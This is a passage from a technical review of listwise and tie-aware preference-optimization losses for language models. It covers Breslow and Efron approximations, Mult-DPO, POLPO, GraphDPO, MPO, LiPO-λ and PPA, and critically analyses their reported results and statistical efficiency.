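There are three well-known treatments. The exact method sums over the possible orders, as the marginal likelihood does. Norman Breslow's approximation keeps all the tied patients in the denominator for each of their deaths. Bradley Efron's removes an average share of their hazard after each one. For a tied group $T$ of $t$ responses with total weight $W_T$, chosen from remaining responses with total weight $W$, the two approximations are

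$$\text{Breslow: } \frac{t! \prod_{i \in T} w_i}{W^t}, \qquad \text{Efron: } \frac{t! \prod_{i \in T} w_i}{\prod_{l=0}^{t-1} \left(W - \frac{l}{t} W_T\right)}.$$

Statisticians usually leave out the constant $t!$, which doesn't affect the fit. These are the probabilities for B and C finishing above D, whose weight is 1:

| Weights of B and C | Exact | Efron | Breslow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.320 |
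| 3 and 4/3 | 0.509 | 0.474 | 0.281 |

Efron's formula is exact when the tied weights are equal, and it is never further from the exact value than Breslow's. Both formulas are close to the exact value when hundreds of patients are at risk and two die on the same day. But in a list of four or eight responses, a tied group often holds most of the remaining weight, and Breslow's formula can be far off.

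Breslow's and Efron's approximations also bring back some of the pressure toward equal scores. When only the tied responses B and C remain, the exact probability is 1 whatever their weights, but both formulas are largest when the weights are equal.

### The bound in Mult-DPO

*Mult-DPO* uses Breslow's formula to train recommender systems, though it arrives there by another route. A user may like several items and ignore many others, with no known order inside either set. The exact sum has $k!$ terms for $k$ liked items, or $2^k$ in a more compact form, which Zhu, Steck and colleagues consider too expensive. Instead, they imagine drawing $k$ items independently, in proportion to weight and with replacement. Their surrogate is the probability of drawing each liked item exactly once. With the policy's scores, the loss is

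$$-\sum_{i \in T} s_\theta(x, y_i) + k \log \sum_{j} e^{s_\theta(x, y_j)},$$

where $T$ is the set of liked items and the second sum runs over all the items. For several levels of preference, the loss adds up one such expression for each level except the lowest, with the second sum covering only that level and those below.

This loss is never lower than the exact loss, so minimizing it reduces an upper bound on the exact loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap between the two is at most $(k-1)\log(1 + W_T/L)$, where $L$ is the total weight of the items below the liked ones. There is no gap when only one item is liked. For B and C above D, the gap is 0.51 and the limit is 1.61.

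The limit grows when the liked items outweigh the rest, which is the goal of training. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend negative examples that the current model still rates highly, and found that these improved recommendations on Goodreads, a book dataset. Large gaps matter because of the pressure toward equal scores. In the example with A at 400, B at 3, C at 4/3 and D at 0.01, the surrogate pushes B down by 0.39 and C up by 0.38, while the exact loss barely moves them.

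The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. NDCG@5 measures how well the top five recommendations match the items a user liked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest preference-training baseline summed pairwise losses over every pair of one liked and one unliked item.

| Dataset | Pairs, 0.5B | Mult-DPO, 0.5B | Pairs, 3B | Mult-DPO, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
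| MovieLens-10M | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| Reddit-V2 | 0.096 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.137 |

Standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.0035, so two of the six gains are small enough to be due to chance. The advantage was largest on Reddit-V2, where each conversation has the most correct answers.

On the MovieLens data, sorting films into four levels by users' star ratings, instead of only liked and not liked, raised NDCG@5 for the smaller model from 0.065 to 0.073. These ratings came from people, but they were for existing films, not model-written text. Zhu and colleagues computed the exact loss only on examples with at most three liked items, to confirm the bound. They judged this subset too small to compare the resulting recommendations, so the experiments don't show how much the approximation affects recommendation quality.

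### Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues used the exact sum to train language models in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Their method, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), is for tasks with several automatic checks, such as a program's unit tests or an instruction's separate requirements.

The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response passes or fails each check. One response beats another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more, which economists call Pareto dominance. Two responses remain unordered if they pass exactly the same checks or if each passes a check the other fails. The loss is the negative log marginal likelihood of these comparisons, computed with DPO's scores. After each update, the policy writes new responses, while the reference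 policy stays fixed.

The usual alternative is to combine the checks into a single reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then pushes each response up or down according to how far its reward is from the group's average. GRPO-All gives a reward only when every check passes, so a group without a perfect response has no effect. GRPO-Rate rewards the fraction of checks passed, so it ranks a program that passes two tests above one that passes a different single test. POLPO leaves those two programs unranked, but a group in which no response dominates another has no effect on training. At most about 1 percent of groups had different results without any dominance.

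Computing the exact sum added little time. With eight responses per prompt, computing the loss took 26 to 203 milliseconds longer per update than GRPO's, less than 0.1 percent of the time for an update. In a separate stress test with 15 tied responses ranked above one other response, an update took 6.5 seconds instead of 5.8. Running the language model takes most of the time, so there is little reason to use Mult-DPO's approximation for lists of up to 16 responses. The reported runs limited the sets that the recursion had to process to a size of 16.

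### Experiments with POLPO

The first experiment used a small artificial task based on FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. In the standard exercise, a program prints Fizz for multiples of 3, Buzz for multiples of 5, FizzBuzz for multiples of both, and the number itself otherwise. The policy was a set of probabilities for filling in three branches of a fixed program. The largest version of the task had about 5.5 million possible fillings, two of which were correct. Each input from 1 to 60 served as a check.

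POLPO reached a 90 percent chance of writing a correct program in all five runs, after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO-All never did within 512,000 programs, because it almost never sampled a correct one. GRPO-Rate succeeded in three of five runs, but in only one when the divisors were 3 and 11, which make 33 the only input divisible by both. After 153,600 programs in that version, GRPO-Rate's programs handled 98 percent of the inputs correctly on average, but had only a 0.03 percent chance of handling 33 correctly, compared with 99 percent for POLPO's. In a version with fewer possible programs, GRPO-All also succeeded in every run, though it needed 131,000 programs, compared with 82,000 for POLPO.

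The other experiments trained language models. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The APPS experiment used the easiest of three difficulty levels. In the AceCode experiment, the model trained on one set of problems and was tested on two other benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. IFM5, MulDimIF and MathIF contain instructions with several checkable requirements, and MathIF also requires a correct answer to a math problem. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose response passed every check. Pairwise DPO trained on every pair in which one response dominated the other, and the graph loss, from *Beyond Pairs*, compares each response with every response it dominates.

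| Test | Before training | GRPO-Rate | Pairwise DPO | Graph loss | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | 30.0 | 42.5 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B | 62.4 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| APPS, easiest level | 20.5 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 65.2 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| MBPP+ | 59.5 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| IFM5 | 27.1 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
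| MulDimIF | 57.3 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| MathIF, with reasoning | 6.2 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 24.8 | 33.8 |

POLPO has the highest score in every row, but some of the margins are tiny. It leads GRPO-Rate by three problems out of 164 on HumanEval+, and pairwise DPO by eight out of 420 on MathIF. When the model answered MathIF problems without reasoning first, POLPO scored 21.4 percent and GRPO-All 20.2 percent. The MBPP, IFM5 and MulDimIF figures are averages over three training runs, but the APPS and AceCode results come from single runs.

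All the labels in these experiments came from verifiers. A verifier returns the same result each time, and a tie means that two responses passed the same checks. The experiments did not test ties that people declare when two responses seem about equally good.

### Changing only the loss

The last three columns of the table are the most useful for judging the marginal likelihood, because pairwise DPO, the graph loss and POLPO all used Pareto dominance to compare responses, the same form of score and the same value of β. On MBPP with the smaller model, POLPO scored 44.73 percent, the graph loss 41.27 and pairwise DPO 39.73. POLPO's leads of 3.5 and 5.0 points have standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.4 across training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. With the larger model, the leads shrink to about 2 points.

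POLPO's loss and the graph loss differ mainly because of ties. They are different functions of the scores in 80 to 90 percent of the coding groups with at least one comparison, in most cases because several responses passed the same checks and beat the same weaker responses. POLPO uses the joint probability that all the tied winners rank above the responses they beat, while the graph loss has a separate term for each winner. With B and C above D, for example, the joint probability is 8/15, and the product of the separate terms is 4/9.

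However, the methods differed in more than the loss. Yamashita and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and for the smaller model on MBPP, POLPO's rate was 2.5 times that of the other two. Pairwise DPO and the graph loss averaged over the comparisons within a prompt, while POLPO divided each prompt's loss by eight regardless of how many comparisons it had, so prompts with more comparisons could have more influence under POLPO. On APPS, all three methods used the same learning rate and POLPO still led by about 4 points, but each method was run only once.

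The instruction-following results are less favorable to the joint loss. On IFM5, where all three methods used the same learning rate and unnormalized losses, the joint loss scored 61.3 percent and pairwise DPO 61.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ties made POLPO's loss differ from the graph loss in about 80 percent of the initial model's groups that had at least one comparison, but handling them jointly brought no clear benefit over pairwise DPO.

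POLPO-Rate, another version of POLPO, tests rankings with ties directly. It uses the same loss but ranks responses by the fraction of tests they pass, leaving responses with equal fractions tied. On MBPP, the smaller model scored 42.0 percent with POLPO-Rate and 42.5 with GRPO-Rate, which treats the same pass rates as ordinary rewards. The larger model scored 67.4 with POLPO-Rate, 66.6 with GRPO-Rate and 67.9 with POLPO.

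Yamashita and colleagues attribute POLPO's lead over POLPO-Rate to the Pareto comparisons. But MBPP problems have only three tests, and the two rules rarely disagree. In POLPO's runs with the smaller model, at most about 8 percent of groups contained responses that the two rules would order differently. So few groups could still produce a 2.7-point gain, but POLPO-Rate's scores also had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. If the two versions are closer than their averages suggest, POLPO's lead over the graph loss and pairwise DPO is probably smaller too.

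A further test, GRPO-Pareto, took the pushes that POLPO would give if all scores were equal and used them as fixed rewards in GRPO. It scored 40.5 percent with the smaller model and 66.2 percent with the larger one, below POLPO both times. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that POLPO needs the likelihood as well as the Pareto comparisons. This result is hard to interpret because β is so small. At β = 0.001, the log ratio between two responses must change by about 95 before one has 10 percent more weight than the other. POLPO's own pushes may therefore have stayed close to their equal-score values for much of training. If so, the gap would come mostly from other differences between the methods, such as GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each response, its limit on the size of policy changes, and its lower learning rate.

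## Which objectives use the whole ranking without computing its probability?

Several teams have trained language models on whole rankings with a surrogate objective, a loss that replaces the likelihood and is easier to compute. The losses below all use the policy's scores for every response to a prompt at once. They differ in how much of the ranking they keep and how they treat the tie between B and C.

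### Comparing each response with everything below it

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023; AAAI 2024) introduced PRO, an early method that contrasts each response in turn with all those ranked below it. These contrasts are the factors of the Plackett–Luce probability. According to the paper, the two differ in purpose, because Plackett–Luce usually combines many rankings of the same items and gives each item its own parameter, while PRO is trained on different responses for every prompt and has to learn general preferences.

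PRO is therefore not a surrogate, despite being called one, and *LiPO*, by Tianqi Liu and colleagues, classifies it as the ListMLE loss. PRO needs a strict order, so the developer has to break the tie between B and C, which adds a false preference.

In *Beyond Pairs*, Ning Liu and colleagues keep these contrasts but remove the ones inside a tied group. Their method, Graph Direct Preference Optimization (GraphDPO), compares each response only with the strictly worse groups. The term for response $i$ is

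$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{w_i}{w_i + L_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the total weight of all responses in lower groups. The loss for a prompt is the average of these terms over the responses that have something below them. In the running example, A's term contains 4/9, because B, C and D are all worse. B's contains 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, because only D is worse, and C's is the same. D has no term. Without the averaging, the three terms correspond to the product

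$$\frac{4}{9} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{16}{81} \approx 0.198.$$

The exact probability of the judge's comparisons was 0.237. The factor for A is correct, but the factors for B and C introduce an error when multiplied. In the race between alarm clocks, B's factor is the probability that B's clock rings before D's, and C's factor is the probability that C's clock rings before D's. Multiplying them treats these events as independent, but both depend on when D's single clock rings. If it rings late, B's and C's clocks are both more likely to ring before it.

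The error is easy to see with three responses of equal weight. Exactly one must come last, so their probabilities of coming last must add up to 1. GraphDPO's product for each outcome is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which gives a total of 3/4. *Beyond Pairs* acknowledges that its objective is a surrogate in general. With a strict ranking there are no tied winners, and the product is exactly the Plackett–Luce probability. With two responses the loss is ordinary DPO.

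Before averaging, a training step pushes A up by 0.56, B and C up by 0.11 each, and D down by 0.78. The loss has no term that compares B with C or directly rewards equal weights, but their shared comparisons with A and D still bring them closer together, as with the marginal likelihood. For example, if the policy gives B a weight of 3 and C a weight of 4/3, the step pushes B down by 0.07 and C up by 0.29. If all the responses to a prompt are tied, the loss has no terms and the prompt has no effect.

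A program can compute the GraphDPO objective in time proportional to the number of responses. It first adds up the weights within each group, which gives 4, 4 and 1 in the example. It then works upwards from the bottom to find the total weight below each group, which is 5 for A and 1 for B and C. One more pass computes each response's term. The experiments used a simpler program whose running time grows with the square of the number of responses, because with at most nine responses either calculation takes negligible time next to running the language model.

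The same formula applies to partial orders that do not form layers, although the amount of computation then grows with the number of comparisons. Ning Liu and colleagues also suggest giving uncertain comparisons a fractional weight, but their experiments include neither extension.

### Two sets instead of a ranking

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, simplify the data further. Their method, MPO, divides the responses to a prompt into a chosen set and a rejected set, and uses the loss

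$$-\log \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} w_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{all}} w_i}.$$

This is the probability that one response, picked with probability proportional to its weight, comes from the chosen set. It has the same form as the arithmetic-mean group loss that Tran and colleagues used for search results. Calculating it takes two sums, so the amount of computation is also proportional to the number of responses. With one response in each set, it reduces to DPO.

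When the responses have numerical quality labels, the weighted version of the method puts those above the prompt's average in the chosen set and the rest in the rejected set. Suppose A has a label of 1, B and C have labels of 0.5, and D has a label of 0. The average is 0.5, so only A is chosen, and the probability is 4/9. This split reduces three levels of quality to two, and the loss no longer reflects that B and C are better than D. If B and C had labels of 0.8, they would join A in the chosen set, the probability would be 8/9, and the loss would no longer reflect that A is better than B and C. Responses with equal labels always go in the same set. If all the labels are equal, no response is above the average, and the developer can skip the prompt.

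MPO can widen the gap between B and C even when both are in the same set. The loss depends on the chosen responses only through their total weight, so training pushes each one up in proportion to its current weight. Suppose A, B and C are chosen, and the policy gives B a weight of 3 and C a weight of 4/3. Training then pushes B up by 0.039 and C by 0.017, which widens the gap between them even though the judge found none. In the rejected set, training pushes the response with the higher weight down more, which narrows the gap.

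The weighted version also adds a bonus to each response's score, proportional to the distance between its label and the average. Responses with extreme labels, such as A and D, therefore have more influence on training. B and C, whose labels equal the average in the first example, get no bonus. Gupta and colleagues argue that this weighting makes the method robust to noise in the labels near the middle.

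### NDCG and pairs weighted by their effect on it

Other surrogates come from research on search engines, where the usual way to grade a list of results is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It starts from a quality label $\psi_i$ for each item and the place $\rho(i)$ where the system under test puts that item. The label determines a gain, and the place determines a discount:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{2^{\psi_i} - 1}{\log_2(1 + \rho(i))}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{the highest possible DCG}}.$$

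DCG multiplies an item's gain by 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43 in the first four places, so mistakes near the top lower the score the most. Responses A, B, C and D, with labels of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, have gains of 1, 0.41, 0.41 and 0. Ranking them in that order gives the highest possible DCG, 1.47, and so an NDCG of 1. Swapping A and B lowers NDCG to 0.85, while swapping C and D lowers it only to 0.98.

Exchanging the tied responses B and C does not change DCG, because exchanging two items changes DCG by the difference in their gains times the difference in their discounts, and items with equal labels have equal gains. A model can therefore reach a perfect NDCG with B and C in either order and with any gap between their scores.

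LiPO-λ, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, uses the size of this change as a weight on each pair:

$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\rho(i))} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\rho(j))}\right|.$$

This is the DPO loss on every clear pair, multiplied by how much swapping the two responses would change NDCG (before normalization). The places $\rho$ come from sorting the responses by the policy's current scores, so the weights change during training. The sum leaves out pairs with equal labels, and pairs with nearly equal labels get little weight. Tianqi Liu and colleagues compare a list labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with one labeled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. ListMLE treats the two lists identically, but LiPO-λ gives the pair of first and last responses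 about fifty times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

The objective does not treat the tied responses entirely equally, however, because the policy's own order must place either B or C first. Suppose both have weights of about 2, with B just ahead. The comparison of A with C then spans two places and has a weight of 0.29, while the comparison of A with B spans one place and has a weight of 0.22. Across all five pairs, training pushes B down by 0.04 and C down by 0.09, so C falls further behind. Once B has a weight of 3 and C has a weight of 4/3, training pushes B down slightly more than C. A small accidental gap between tied responses can therefore grow, but not indefinitely.

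Computing the loss requires one sort and a sum over pairs, which takes little computation for eight responses. Producing the labels takes more. Tianqi Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare every pair of responses to produce them, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list length.

### Sorting with a gradient

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train on NDCG more directly. They point out that a low average loss over pairs does not guarantee the right order. If three responses, from best to worst, have scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the average pair loss is 0.662. That is lower than the 0.693 that equal scores would give, yet the last two responses are in the wrong order. This mistake lowers NDCG, but NDCG has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order, and therefore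 NDCG, unchanged.

Their method, PPA, replaces the ordinary sort with a smooth one called NeuralSort. An ordinary sort puts one response in each place. NeuralSort divides each place among the responses. The share of place $r$ that response $j$ gets is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{(K + 1 - 2r)\, s_j - \sum_{k} |s_j - s_k|}{\eta}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of responses and $\eta$ is a temperature. The response that really belongs in place $r$ has the largest numerator. At a temperature near zero it gets almost the whole place, and at higher temperatures its neighbors get larger shares.

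With the example's weights and a temperature of 1, A gets 50 percent of first place, B and C get 25 percent each, and D gets about 1 percent. For second place, B and C get 38 percent each, A gets 19 and D gets 5. The shares of each place add up to 100 percent, but B's shares over all four places add up to 126 percent and A's to 74. Sinkhorn scaling corrects this in NeuralSort's output by repeatedly rescaling the columns and rows of the table until every response fills exactly one place. The gain at each place is then the average of the responses' gains, weighted by their shares. Putting these averages into the NDCG formula gives 0.93 for the example, although the true NDCG is 1. The training loss is the negative of this smoothed value.

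B and C have the same gain, so moving shares of a place between them does not change the smoothed NDCG, which also does not depend on their order. A large gap between their weights can still lower it. If B's weight rises to 3 and C's falls to 4/3, the true NDCG remains 1, but the smoothed value falls from 0.93 to 0.92 because B takes a larger share of A's place and D takes a larger share of C's. The shared comparisons with A and D again mildly and indirectly favour equal weights for B and C.

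ApproxNDCG, another smooth version that Zhao and colleagues tested, handles ties less well. It estimates a response's place as 1 plus a smooth count of the responses that score higher. When B and C have equal scores, each counts as half ahead of the other, and with a sharp count both are at place 2.5. The discount curve is steeper near the top, so two responses at place 2.5 add slightly less to NDCG than one at place 2 and one at place 3. The loss therefore falls when the policy separates the tied pair, whichever one it puts first.

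For a list of eight responses, PPA's sorting took 37 milliseconds, mostly because of 50 rounds of Sinkhorn scaling, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for DPO's pairs. The difference had no visible effect on total training time, which depended mainly on the number of responses. Training Mistral-7B on eight responses took 11.7 hours with PPA and 12.6 hours with DPO on all pairs, while DPO on only two responses took 3.5 hours.

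### Results with labels from reward models

The LiPO experiments date from early 2024 and used T5, an older family of models. A policy with 770 million parameters generated eight responses to each prompt. A reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, estimated each response's chance of beating each of the others, and the average of these chances became its label. Such labels are almost never exactly equal, so the experiments provide little evidence about ties. The pairwise baseline trained on all the pairs from the same eight responses, which makes the comparison between losses fair in one important respect.

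The table shows how often, in percent, a PaLM 2 model preferred the policy's output to the reference text. TL;DR is the summarization dataset described earlier, and Anthropic HH contains conversations with an assistant.

| Training | TL;DR | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| ListMLE (PRO, listwise DPO) | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

Each figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±1 point. The gain on Anthropic HH is clear, and the one on TL;DR is borderline. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ scored 1.4 points higher than pairwise DPO on TL;DR and 1.0 higher on Anthropic HH. ListMLE never clearly beat pairwise training, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues attribute to the fact that it enforces a strict order however close the labels are. Making either part of the weight constant also lowered LiPO-λ's results.

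People compared the outputs of the three smaller models side by side. On TL;DR, they chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best 40 percent of the time, pairwise DPO's 19 percent and ListMLE's 16 percent, with no single winner in the remaining cases. On Anthropic HH, the figures were 27, 20 and 20 percent. These human comparisons are stronger evidence than the reward model's evaluation, because the same reward model labeled the training data.

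Another test used human rankings from the OpenAssistant dataset, with 2,600 prompts that each had three ranked responses, and 155 prompts for testing. LiPO-λ won 27.1 percent of comparisons, pairwise DPO 25.5 percent and ListMLE 23.5 percent. LiPO-λ's lead over pairwise DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

Zhao and colleagues used newer models and a larger set of baselines. Despite the "human judgments" in their title, the labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model. They combined responses from UltraFeedback with others written by a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, and kept eight for each of about 60,000 prompts, always including the two with the highest labels and the two with the lowest. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with its starting point on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. These are the win rates in percent, where dashes mark combinations without a published result:

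| Training | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 58.0 | 74.8 | – |
| DPO, best against each other response | 58.7 | 86.7 | – |
| DPO, all pairs | 57.2 | 82.8 | 59.6 |
| ListMLE | 57.1 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 58.7 | 86.1 | 60.4 |
| PPA | 61.6 | 87.5 | 61.3 |

Only the first row used fewer than eight responses. For Mistral, moving from two responses to eight raised DPO's win rate by 8 to 12 points, and replacing DPO's best version with PPA added less than 1 point. Most of PPA's gain over DPO trained on only the best and worst responses therefore came from the extra data, so that comparison alone would have overstated the effect of PPA's loss.

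PPA has the highest figure in every column, but it leads the best pairwise loss by only 0.6 to 1.1 points, and each figure has a standard error of more than 1 point. The best pairwise loss was SLiC with Qwen (61.0 percent) and Llama (60.2), and RankNet with Mistral (86.9). SLiC stops separating a pair once the score gap passes a fixed margin. PPA did not always lead on other tests. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model scored 61.6 percent with DPO on all pairs and 60.2 with PPA. With Mistral, LiPO-λ did better than PPA on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, and DPO on all pairs beat PPA by a fraction of a point under both reward models used as judges.

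Twenty people also compared 300 pairs of outputs. They preferred PPA's output 68 percent of the time against the starting model, 55 percent against DPO and 54 percent against LiPO-λ. If each matchup had 100 pairs, the results against DPO and LiPO-λ are within 1 standard error of an even split.

The most informative experiment varied the temperature. Lowering it made the smoothed value follow the true NDCG more closely, but the trained models got worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons. The steps in NDCG leave large regions without a gradient, and a sharp sort forces an order on good responses whose labels are nearly equal. If so, PPA works partly because it does not approximate NDCG too closely. Removing the Sinkhorn step cut the Qwen model's win rate from 64.3 to 57.3 percent, as judged by a reward model that compares pairs.

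Gupta and colleagues used MPO to train several models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on UltraFeedback responses. They report that it improved the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by up to about 17.5 percent over the best earlier method. If the DPO baseline trained on only the best and worst responses, as is usual, part of any gain over it may come from the extra data. *Beyond Pairs* provides a more controlled comparison. Its baselines include MPO, PRO and LiPO-λ with eight responses per prompt.

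### Results with verified answers

Ning Liu and colleagues tested GraphDPO on tasks that a program can check. For GSM8K and the harder competition problems of MATH, they trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and labeled each response right or wrong. For APPS, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and labeled each program with the fraction of hidden tests it passed. The policy generated eight new responses to each prompt during training. They gradually reduced an explicit penalty for departing from the reference policy, which reached zero by the end.

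When a verified solution exists, GraphDPO can also use it as an anchor. The developer adds the solution to the list above every response it beats and gives it a separate loss term, so the policy can learn even when all eight of its own attempts fail. On GSM8K, the term's weight starts at 2.5 and declines to 1, because a better policy produces more correct responses itself.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 and the pass rate on APPS, all in percent. SWEPO is a weighted method related to MPO, by the same researchers.

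| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO, best and worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| MPO | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO, with verified solutions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

GraphDPO leads throughout, even without verified solutions. Its 2-point lead over LiPO-λ on MATH-500 amounts to ten of the 500 problems. The 4-point lead on APPS, measured on 1,000 problems, is more convincing. The very low starting score on MATH-500 probably reflects the limit of 2,000 tokens per response, which is tight for a model that reasons at length. Some of the improvement under every method may therefore come from learning to finish within that limit.

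For the DPO baseline, the software picked the best and worst of the eight responses, so the baseline trained on only one pair per prompt. The difference between its results and GraphDPO's therefore does not measure the value of the loss. The experiment lacks a comparison with DPO trained on every clear pair. Yamashita and colleagues included that baseline in their tests of POLPO, and the graph loss had no consistent advantage over it.

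PRO provides a better comparison, because it used all eight responses and differs from GraphDPO mainly in ordering the tied ones arbitrarily. On GSM8K, where every response is either right or wrong, GraphDPO scored 3.6 points higher. With only two responses per prompt, GraphDPO scored 88.8 percent and PRO 86.7. In that case the two methods have the same loss when one response is right and the other wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, GraphDPO skips the pair, while PRO still trains the model to prefer one of them. Each figure comes from one run, but together they suggest that more than half of GraphDPO's advantage over PRO comes from not training on arbitrary preferences. Dropping the tied pairs from ordinary DPO would also avoid these preferences.

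With two responses and no tie, GraphDPO is the same as ordinary DPO. Yet it reached 88.8 percent, compared with 87.1 percent for the DPO baseline, which could choose its pair from eight responses. Random variation may explain part of the gap, since the baseline's standard deviation across runs was 0.8 points. Any remaining gap must come from a difference between the training procedures other than the loss.

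*Beyond Pairs* also credits its treatment of ties for GraphDPO's lead over LiPO-λ, which it describes as requiring a strict order. The LiPO-λ formula does not require one, because it sums only over pairs with different labels. If the baseline's software did not break ties first, LiPO-λ, like GraphDPO, made no comparison between two correct answers. The 2.8-point lead on GSM8K would then have to come from how GraphDPO combines comparisons between answers with different labels, or from tuning.

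The comparison with MPO on GSM8K is easier to interpret because both methods used all the responses, and dividing them into MPO's two sets loses no information when answers are only right or wrong. MPO's loss is low if any correct response has a high weight, whereas GraphDPO's loss has a separate term for each correct response. GraphDPO scored 2.4 points higher, which Ning Liu and colleagues attribute to these separate terms.

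The GraphDPO paper gives one more argument for using several levels, which is that GraphDPO's gains on APPS were larger on problems with more levels. It raised the pass rate by 17 points on problems where the untrained model's eight programs fell into two levels, by 26 points where they fell into three, and by 36 points where they fell into four or more, though only 13 problems were in the last group. These gains are relative to the untrained model, and the paper gives no such breakdown for the other methods. Any training may help most on problems where the untrained model often reaches partial solutions.

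Verified solutions helped most when the policy wrote few responses. On GSM8K they added 3.0 points with two responses per prompt and 0.3 with eight. Adding the same solutions to PRO with eight responses lowered its score from 88.7 to 88.3, so they do not explain GraphDPO's lead over PRO.

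## What can a ranking teach that its pairs cannot?

If all judges rank according to one Plackett–Luce model, pairs and whole rankings lead to the same scores, though whole rankings need somewhat less data. Whole rankings can teach more when judges disagree, because they can reveal groups of judges with similar opinions that no number of separate, anonymous pairs would show.

### One model for everyone

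Under Plackett–Luce, each pair in a longer ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same weights, as *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) notes. Suppose many judges rank A, B, C and D according to weights 4, 2, 2 and 1, and a developer splits every ranking into its six pairs. A beats D in 80 percent of the rankings, and B beats D in two thirds. The average loss for a pair is lowest when the model's predicted win probability matches the win frequency. The true weights achieve this for all six pairs, so with enough data the pairwise fit recovers them. Pairs from the same ranking are correlated, but this does not change their average loss.

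Fitting whole rankings rather than their pairs does affect precision. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true score is a linear function of known features, as if a developer trained only the last layer of a reward model. It compares fitting the full Plackett–Luce probability with InstructGPT's method of fitting all the pairs. Both estimates converge to the true parameters as the number of rankings grows, but the full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance in the limit. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, the full likelihood gave the smaller error, and the gap was wider with nine responses.

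The theorem leaves open how large the difference is, but the case of equal weights has a simple answer. A choice among $m$ remaining responses contributes Fisher information in proportion to $1 - 1/m$. A ranking of $K$ responses therefore contributes $K - H_K$, where $H_K = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$, and a single comparison contributes 1/2. The share of this information that the pairwise fit uses is

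$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}.$$

| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Worth in separate comparisons | Share used by the pairwise fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 94% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 92% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 88% |

The third column gives the number of independent comparisons, between randomly chosen pairs of the same responses, that would be equally informative. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are only as informative as about 12 independent ones, because so many of them follow from the others. The pairwise fit still uses most of the information. To reach the same precision as the full likelihood, it needs about 7 percent more rankings with four responses and 14 percent more with nine.

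In Tang and Feng's experiment, Plackett–Luce beat DPO trained on the seven pairs from each top-2 list. For five responses of equal weight, those pairs lose only about 1 percent of the information in the list, so statistical efficiency is unlikely to explain the gap.

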